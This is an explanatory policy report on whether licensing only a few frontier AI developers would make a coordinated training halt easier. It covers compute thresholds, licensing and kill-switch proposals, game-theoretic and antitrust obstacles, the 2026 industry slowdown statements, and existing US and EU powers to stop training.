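# Would licensing only a few frontier AI developers make a coordinated training halt easier?

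## The proposal: a few licensed developers who can be told to stop

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require anyone training the most capable artificial intelligence systems to get permission from a government or an international body. Some of the proposals would keep the number of permitted developers small, and a few would allow only one. Advocates give several reasons for this limit, including security against theft and an end to racing between companies. They also argue that if a handful of known organisations do all the dangerous training, an authority that sees trouble coming can tell them all to halt and can check that they have. No international licence of this kind exists, so nobody has yet given such an order.

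Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on a large body of data and tasks. Developers use thousands of specialised chips at a time for this and measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Several of the proposals set a threshold at 10^24 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take almost 32 years to reach that threshold, and a thousand such chips would take just under twelve days. Frontier training is training at or near the highest capability yet reached. Once training ends, whoever holds the weights can run the model, which is called inference.

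*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found two main reasons for setting the threshold in FLOP. Using more computing power (compute) in training tends to produce more capable models, and compute is a physical resource that inspectors can find and count. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective each year because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it falls threefold annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, well below an unchanged threshold.

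Researchers also disagree about which computing to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would add later refinement and even the computing used to answer users. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* uses a very wide definition that includes every computation whose result could have changed a given output. Under a narrow definition, a developer could stay below the licensing threshold by moving work out of the main run.

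### What a licence would permit

A training licence lets a developer exceed a compute threshold on certain conditions, and the authority that grants it can revoke it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out one of the more concrete versions. A developer would need a training licence before exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and would have to file risk management plans, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP a second would need a separate compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Companies building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the new product made the model significantly more capable. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges,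 and a safety board could order a model shut down.

The brief does not cap the number of licences. Any company that met the conditions could have one, and if the field stayed small, that would be because frontier training is so expensive. The argument about halting depends on the regulator having only a few companies to contact. The regulator can guarantee that only by picking a few companies, such as three, rather than licensing every company that qualifies.

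A licence can also take the form of a signal to a chip. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips that would perform a fixed amount of training or inference and then wait for fresh permission. The authority could turn a model off by withholding the next signal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a mutual version for states, a scenario from earlier work in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development alone. A hardware licence would lapse by itself, so a halt would not depend on someone revoking the licence and the developer obeying. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version, but Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around such mechanisms if inspectors did not know where the chips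 were.

### Emergency pause, conditional halt, pacing

In a halt, every developer the rules cover stops frontier training. People who call for a halt often mean different things by it.

An emergency pause is a halt that an authority orders at short notice, after an incident or a warning sign. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) give it three parts: officials who can detect danger, an alarm that reaches the right people, and a "kill switch". To use the switch, an official tells the developer, or the company that supplies its computing power, to end a training run or withdraw a model from use. Because this chain of calls could easily fail in an emergency, Miotti and Wasil want governments to rehearse it every few months. In one suggested drill, the government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

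In a conditional halt, the parties agree in advance to stop if a stated condition occurs. Scholefield and colleagues propose something close to this in their review, called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models, such as the one in Britain) would choose a compute threshold. They would examine models above it during development, at intervals they approved, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If a developer could not convince the institutes that its model posed no unacceptable risk, the states that had signed the treaty would have to make sure the model's development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

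The duty to pause applies only to the model that failed, so a rival whose model had passed could go on training. Stopping every developer would require a finding against every developer's models, or an extra rule that one failure stops them all. The institutes judge whether a model has failed, but each state has to enforce the pause.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping training. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" automated AI research, meaning AI research done by AI systems. The American think tank IFP, in a 2026 report on the letter, found the term vague and proposed a definition under which governments would specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks. Past a set threshold, governments would give companies incentives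 to move chips and staff to other work, such as safety research or new applications. A company could comply fully without stopping any training run, and IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

A cap on compute is not a halt either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that under proposals like that of Scher and colleagues, even a cap set below what developers commonly use would leave them free to improve their models through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why their agreement also restricts some research.

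### Four answers to the question of who may train

At present, anyone who can afford to train a frontier model may do so. Some laws impose duties on developers of the largest models but don't require permission to train them. Scholefield and colleagues mention the EU's AI Act, which classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, which required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP.

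Under this kind of licensing scheme, only a few licensees may train frontier AI. ControlAI's proposed licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP is one version, if few companies qualify. Aguirre combines licences with a ceiling: developers would need licences whose demands rise with a system's capability, and nobody could put more than 10^27 FLOP into a model's output. The first phase of *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, also fits. It consists of national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for twenty years. These include licences for models above a certain size, and regulators who could end a training run, close a project or revoke a licence permanently. The next phase adds international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states, and in the last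 phase scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

In an emergency, the plan would require the developer or the compute provider to shut the model down if the authorities called on it to do so. A reader who commented on the published summary of *A Narrow Path* worried that these companies may be slow to act because a shutdown would lose them money. The commenter suggested letting the regulator shut the model down itself and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly. The concern seems sound, though a regulator facing large claims for damages might hesitate too.

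Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international project that would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, and suggest 10^24 FLOP. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work.) They also sketch a version with two compute thresholds, in which national authorities would monitor and audit training above the lower one and prohibit it by default above the higher. Inside MAGIC, supervisors could abort a run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. If the consortium could not prove its models safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would accept the moratorium on everyone else. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for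 AI*, considers a project with narrower membership, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, and warns that building such institutions may take years or decades.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any developer from training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. The ban would immediately rule out training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The restrictions might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI in the meantime and that the United States would give up its lead.

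Scher and colleagues also doubt that licensing a few developers now would let governments stop them in time, as defenders of licensing expect. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so the order to stop may come after the dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control its use as well as further training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same agreement, aims to ensure that governments can still restrict further development if they later judge it too risky.

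In practice, these arrangements overlap. Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which is hard to distinguish from a few licensed developers. In Miotti and Wasil's version, companies could still train below the level reserved for MAGIC if they produced positive evidence of safety. The approved tier in Scher and colleagues' agreement is effectively a licence, but at a much lower level of compute.

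### The argument in four premises

The case for few licensees rarely appears as a single argument. Put together from the plans, it runs as follows.

1. An authority can reach a few developers, and bring them to agreement, more quickly than many.
2. It can suspend a licence under powers it already has, without waiting for a new law.
3. Its supervisors already work inside the licensed developers.
4. Everyone else is already barred from training at that level.

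If all four hold, a halt should be faster to arrange and harder to cheat on than one that governments improvise among unlicensed companies.

The claim about small numbers is tested when developers try to agree on a halt and when the authority orders one. The high cost of the work gives the claim some support. Hausenloy and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors in the world, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. Aguirre also counts it as a merit of compute limits that they place requirements on only a few major companies. A small group can be contacted quickly, but its members may still be slow to agree, and each refusal matters more.

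If developers need a licence to train frontier models, an authority can order a halt by suspending their licences, without a new law. This helps when the halt is ordered, and again when the licensees and their allies in government push back. Without licensing, officials must find a legal ground for forbidding what a company was free to do, and Aguirre suggests that legislatures should create a route for judges to order dangerous training stopped. How much licensing helps depends on the grounds for suspension that the licence lists, and on whether anyone is willing to use them.

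Supervisors are useful when training has to stop and someone has to confirm that it has. The plans differ more on supervision than the argument implies. Hausenloy and colleagues want "constant oversight" of models during training, while Scholefield and colleagues ask for evaluations at intervals. ControlAI's brief calls for oversight and safety standards but does not mention resident inspectors. So a licence does not automatically put an inspector on site. The authority would have to add a condition requiring an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside inspector with the continuing access of an employee, and pay for it.

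A halt by the licensees tests whether the bar on everyone else holds. A licence binds only developers the authority can reach, and outsiders include hidden projects, developers in states that never joined, and companies that were refused a licence. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for the next developer to catch up. If the bar fails, the other three premises make matters worse in one respect, because they ensure that the developers who stop are the supervised ones.

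None of the premises concerns restarting training. Before training resumed, Scher and colleagues would want, among other things, a research field with years of demonstrated success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and licensing only a few developers would not help create one.

### Few developers, licensed developers, few buildings

A halt can be easier if there are few developers, if developers need licences, or if the chips are in few places. The plans tend to combine these conditions, but each can be true without the others.

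ControlAI's scheme would license developers without limiting their number. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and stop dangerous work by cutting off access. These facilities could in principle serve dozens of research groups, and the organisation could still halt them all. If a single company instead spread its training over many sites, an authority would know which company to order to stop but would depend on it to obey, since officials cannot inspect or shut down chips without knowing where they are, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out.

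As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, are some months behind. None of these developers needs a licence to train models. A government could already speak to the leading developers directly, and some might be willing to listen. According to IFP, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and Demis Hassabis, a former chief executive of Google DeepMind, have all publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of development.

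There are already few frontier developers without licensing. Licensing might keep the number small if falling costs would otherwise bring in more developers; Miotti and Wasil warned in 2023 that the favourable conditions might not last. Apart from that, licensing could make a halt easier only through the power to suspend licences, the inspectors, and the ban on unlicensed developers.

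## Getting rival developers to agree to stop together

Frontier developers can stop training without anyone's permission. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

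Suppose two rival developers must each choose whether to halt training or continue. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 3. If both continue, they race, and each gets 1. If only one continues, it takes the lead and gets 5, while the other gets 0. Both would rather halt together than race, but each does better by continuing, whether its rival halts (5 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). So both continue, and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the AI labs' position in the summer of 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

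The argument for licensing assumes that a few developers can escape this dilemma more easily than many. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose every developer promises to halt and each keeps its promise with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* developers comply is 0.95ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows. If they have to rely on one another's word, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs must trust each other.

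| Developers | Probability that all comply | Pairs that must trust each other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 190 |

If all the developers trusted the same inspector, they would not need to trust each other. Twenty developers would then need 20 relationships of trust instead of 190, while three would still need three. A competent licensing authority would therefore help a large group more than a small one, and having few licensees would matter less.

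The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because developers watch one another closely and one breach could lead all the others to resume training. This possibility strengthens the case for licensing only a few developers. Such a chain reaction would not change the probability that everyone complies, but it would make a breach much more damaging. Among twenty independent developers, 19 on average keep to the halt, even though someone will probably break it. If one breach makes all the others resume, the average falls to about seven. Among three developers, it falls only from 2.85 to 2.57.

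Developers may also comply or defect for the same reason, such as a frightening incident or a rumour about a foreign rival. If their decisions always matched, the chance of full compliance would be 0.95 whether there were three developers or twenty.

A developer has less reason to break the halt if it expects that doing so would end it. Suppose the developers choose again every month, and each values next month's payoff at a fraction *d* of this month's. Keeping to the halt forever brings 3 a month, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking it brings 5 once and then 1 a month from the resulting race, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the halt is better if *d* is at least 0.5, a modest requirement. But a month's secret lead in AI could be worth far more than 5. If it were worth 20, *d* would have to be about 0.9. If a month were long enough to win the race outright, the threat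 to resume training would not deter any developer from breaking the halt.

The temptation to cheat would grow during a halt, even with only two parties to the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Compute would keep growing during the pause even if both sides complied, so a secret project would need less time to reach the frozen frontier in the fifth year than in the first, despite starting just as far behind.

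### What is known about group size

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that small groups cooperate better than large ones. He argued that large groups tend to provide too little of any good that all their members share, because each member receives only a small part of the benefit of its own contribution and organising becomes harder as the group grows. In a small group, members notice who has failed to contribute, and one of them may gain enough to provide the whole good alone.

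Olson's point about noticing also applies to a halt among a few developers, but his point about one member providing the good alone does not, because no developer can bring about a halt while its rivals keep training. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay, which Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment on how the number of competing firms affects collusion. Participants acted as firms and repeatedly chose how much of an identical product to make. If all the firms held back, the price rose and they earned more together, but each could earn still more by producing extra. These incentives resemble those of a halt. Groups had two, three, four or five firms, and their members stayed the same throughout and could not communicate. Pairs managed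 some collusion. Groups of three produced roughly what theory predicts for firms that each maximize their own profit. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced more than predicted.

Most of the advantage of having few firms had disappeared once there were three, so using licensing to cut the field from twenty developers to five might do little by itself to help them agree to a halt, and the frontier already has few developers.

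However, a later experiment by Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that talking helps firms coordinate. Groups of two to eight firms set prices, with and without a chance to discuss them. Discussion raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Developers arranging a halt would want to talk, so the silent experiment probably understates how well five or six of them could coordinate. But both experiments involved small sums of money, and no participant could permanently win the whole market by defecting.

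Fewer competitors may also make the race less dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

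In the model, letting teams know one another's capabilities can also, surprisingly, raise the risk of disaster. Let capability range from 0 to 1, and suppose that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. The risk of disaster is then 67% with three teams and 83% with six. If every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up, which averages 1/(*n* + 1), and the risk rises to 75% with three teams and 86% with six. It rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that cannot see its rivals only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little.

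The model does not let teams agree to stop, so it gives no direct evidence about whether they would. But it does give inspectors a reason to be careful about what they reveal. Developers need to know whether their rivals have stopped training, but not how capable their rivals' models are. If the halt later collapsed, knowing those capabilities could make the renewed race more dangerous.

### A halt that scientists arranged themselves

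Biologists once voluntarily paused a line of research even though the number of scientists who had to stop was not small. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, and nobody is known to have broken it. That month, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk.

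Many laboratories in several countries could have done these experiments, so agreement does not always require a small group. But the moratorium was much less demanding than an AI halt would be. It covered a narrow set of experiments for about seven months, and most of the researchers depended on public funders, who could set conditions. Few had a commercial stake, since the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. Berg, looking back in *Nature* in 2008, advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to settle such questions with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field, as they now do in frontier AI.

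### Coordinated pausing and the law on cartels

Felstead considers *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) the most developed plan for a halt among rival AI companies. It starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, withdraws it and similar models from use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

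One failed test would therefore stop several companies, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not do. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a test result must be to stop work, and how similar two models must be before the failure of one stops work on the other. They describe four ways of running the scheme, and Felstead has assessed the legal risk of each under American antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies.

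| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restarting | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor | Between the two |
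| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Largely gone |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that refused to pause could cause severe harm. They doubt that companies would sign a binding pausing agreement, and a company that did sign could still pay the penalty and carry on. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best compromise between what would benefit society and what companies might accept, though a company might join only if its main competitors did. With several auditors instead of one, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

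An agreement between developers to pause could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without this weighing. A pausing agreement is, in form, a promise among competitors not to develop or release products. Good intentions may not help. Felstead recounts that an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

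The commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that would make a halt hold would also help a plaintiff prove in court that the companies had an agreement. Having only a few developers doesn't reduce that legal risk. Huck and colleagues were studying collusion, and antitrust law exists partly because a few large firms can collude.

People disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). When asked about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, most respondents opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. There is less guidance now than there used to be. According to ITIF's *Comments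 to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew the long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term, and the two agencies asked in February 2026 what might replace them.

A regulator's order would remove most of the problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop when their models crossed a set threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The same reasoning should apply if a licensing authority suspended every licence, because each licensee would be following an order and would not need to agree anything with its rivals. The US has no such statute. The MONITOR Act, one of the bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would require developers to have a licence to release an advanced model.

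A halt order would protect developers from antitrust liability only if it were legally binding. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to support prices by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Laboratories that paused together because an official suggested it might be similarly exposed. Licensees might also be exposed if they privately agreed to stop for longer, or to halt more work, than the authority had required. Because the protection comes from legal compulsion, it would not depend on the number of licensees.

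### The slowdown statements of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers came closer than ever to agreeing on restraint. In February, however, Anthropic dropped a commitment, in its safety policy since 2023, to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In a June essay, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Both positions fit the prisoner's dilemma well, since a developer facing that dilemma refuses to stop alone but offers to stop if others do.

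The employees' letter of late July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), described the same trap, saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet, and that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

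On 12 September, the heads of the companies publicly went further (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m., Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that Amodei was right, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

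Those details included nearly everything an agreement would need. Amodei's essay called for pacing, not a halt. It proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The four men had endorsed a slower pace without saying how much slower, who would measure it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also named no trigger for a halt. No Chinese developer took part, and Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

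David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show they wanted favourable regulation.

Even this loose consensus brought a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. As Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they alleged that the companies had made an illegal agreement, mainly through the statements of 12 September, and that the coordination had begun to take shape with the July letter. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. These are only allegations, and four public endorsements of a general aim look much weaker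 than a signed agreement to pause. Still, the suit shows company lawyers that even a vague joint statement can get a company sued.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the companies' request a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed a broader request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

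In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation that included a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. He wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

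A licensing authority might answer the objection that a halt is infeasible, because it could verify the halt and bind every competitor to it. The objection that a halt is undesirable is harder to answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer a joint halt to racing, and only mistrust prevents it. Amodei, however, prefers a slower race to a halt. If even one of three licensees shares that preference, neither better verification nor fewer developers will bring about a voluntary halt, and the authority would have to order one against that licensee's wishes.

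## Who can order a halt, on what grounds, and what it covers

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models out of use, although nobody had needed a licence to train them. An export control directive of 12 June required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic disputed the grounds but obeyed. It disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it could not tell which customers were foreign. By 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The technology commentator Michael Parekh writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*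 (2026) that the models were off the market for twenty days and that the government restricted OpenAI's models next.

So officials can act against an unlicensed company almost overnight if an existing law applies. Export control law applied because the order concerned who could use a finished model. Anthropic could still train its next model, though perhaps more slowly while its foreign staff lacked its best tools.

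### Powers that exist in December 2026

No American official clearly has the power to order a company to stop training. A president would have to find a statute that allowed it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

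One possible legal basis for a halt is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Biden administration's 2023 order used the Act's information-gathering powers to require reports on large training runs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, mentions the Act as a way to control the supply of compute. A president might, for example, assign so many chips to other work that too few remained for frontier training. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things made, so a company ordered to leave its chips idle would have a good argument against the order in court. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

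The European Commission has more explicit powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require a developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model on the European market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When Amodei called for outside evaluators and coordination on safety in September, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of this was already law in Europe. The Commission has some power over training, since a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's expected investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may test how far that exemption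 goes.

California, New York and Illinois have passed what Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls transparency legislation. These laws make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's is in force, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. State officials can fine a company that neglects these duties, but the laws don't let them halt a training run.

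The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers most of the major AI companies but isn't legally binding. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. In December, the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters. An auditor who found something alarming could tell the company's board, but no official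 could use the Accord to order a halt.

### The powers Amodei has asked for

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would first have to find an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. The law would also need protections against political favouritism. The power would not cover training, and a developer could still keep a dangerous model for its own use.

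His November principles go further, even though he considers a halt undesirable. The government could also block internal training and internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under "a well-defined administrative process", according to the passages that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run even when no disaster was imminent. On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capability but, as Parekh notes, did not say who would enforce them.

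| Power | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Hardly, because development before release is exempt | Yes, in the EU |
| US export controls | In force; used on AI models in June 2026 | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Depends on renewal by Congress | Perhaps, by allocating compute elsewhere | Untested |
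| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | No |
| Amodei's June proposal | Not law | No | Yes |
| Amodei's November proposal | Not law | Yes | Yes |

Amodei's November proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, without limiting how many there could be. So Congress could create a power to halt training without choosing a few licensees. The main difference from licensing is that developers could train without prior approval unless the agency blocked them.

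Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, could then add its own power to order a halt.

### Suspending a licence

With a licensing statute, an agency could halt training without stretching an export rule or a Korean War statute to cover it. But the US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to give a licensee written notice and a chance to correct the problem before starting proceedings to suspend the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the licensee broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An emergency pause would probably qualify for this exception, but a halt meant to give researchers time to catch up might not.

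The same Act makes it harder to have licences lapse automatically, as in Aguirre's plan for chips that stop and wait for fresh permission. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays valid until the agency decides. Unless Congress wrote an exception into the AI statute, a developer could keep training for as long as the agency delayed its decision.

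### What sets off the order

The grounds for a halt could be a failed capability test, an incident, an estimate of risk, or a set date. They differ in how quickly they can trigger a halt and how much room they leave for dispute.

| Trigger | Speed | False alarms | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed capability test | Fast once testers have a result, but the model already exists | Depend on the pass mark | Whether the test measures real danger |
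| Incident | Fast if the developer reports it | Few | How serious it was, and whether other developers share the fault |
| Risk estimate | Slow to prepare, but can come before training | Hard to recognise even afterwards | Very wide |
| Date | Immediate, and known in advance | Nothing to misread, but the date may not match the danger | Almost none |

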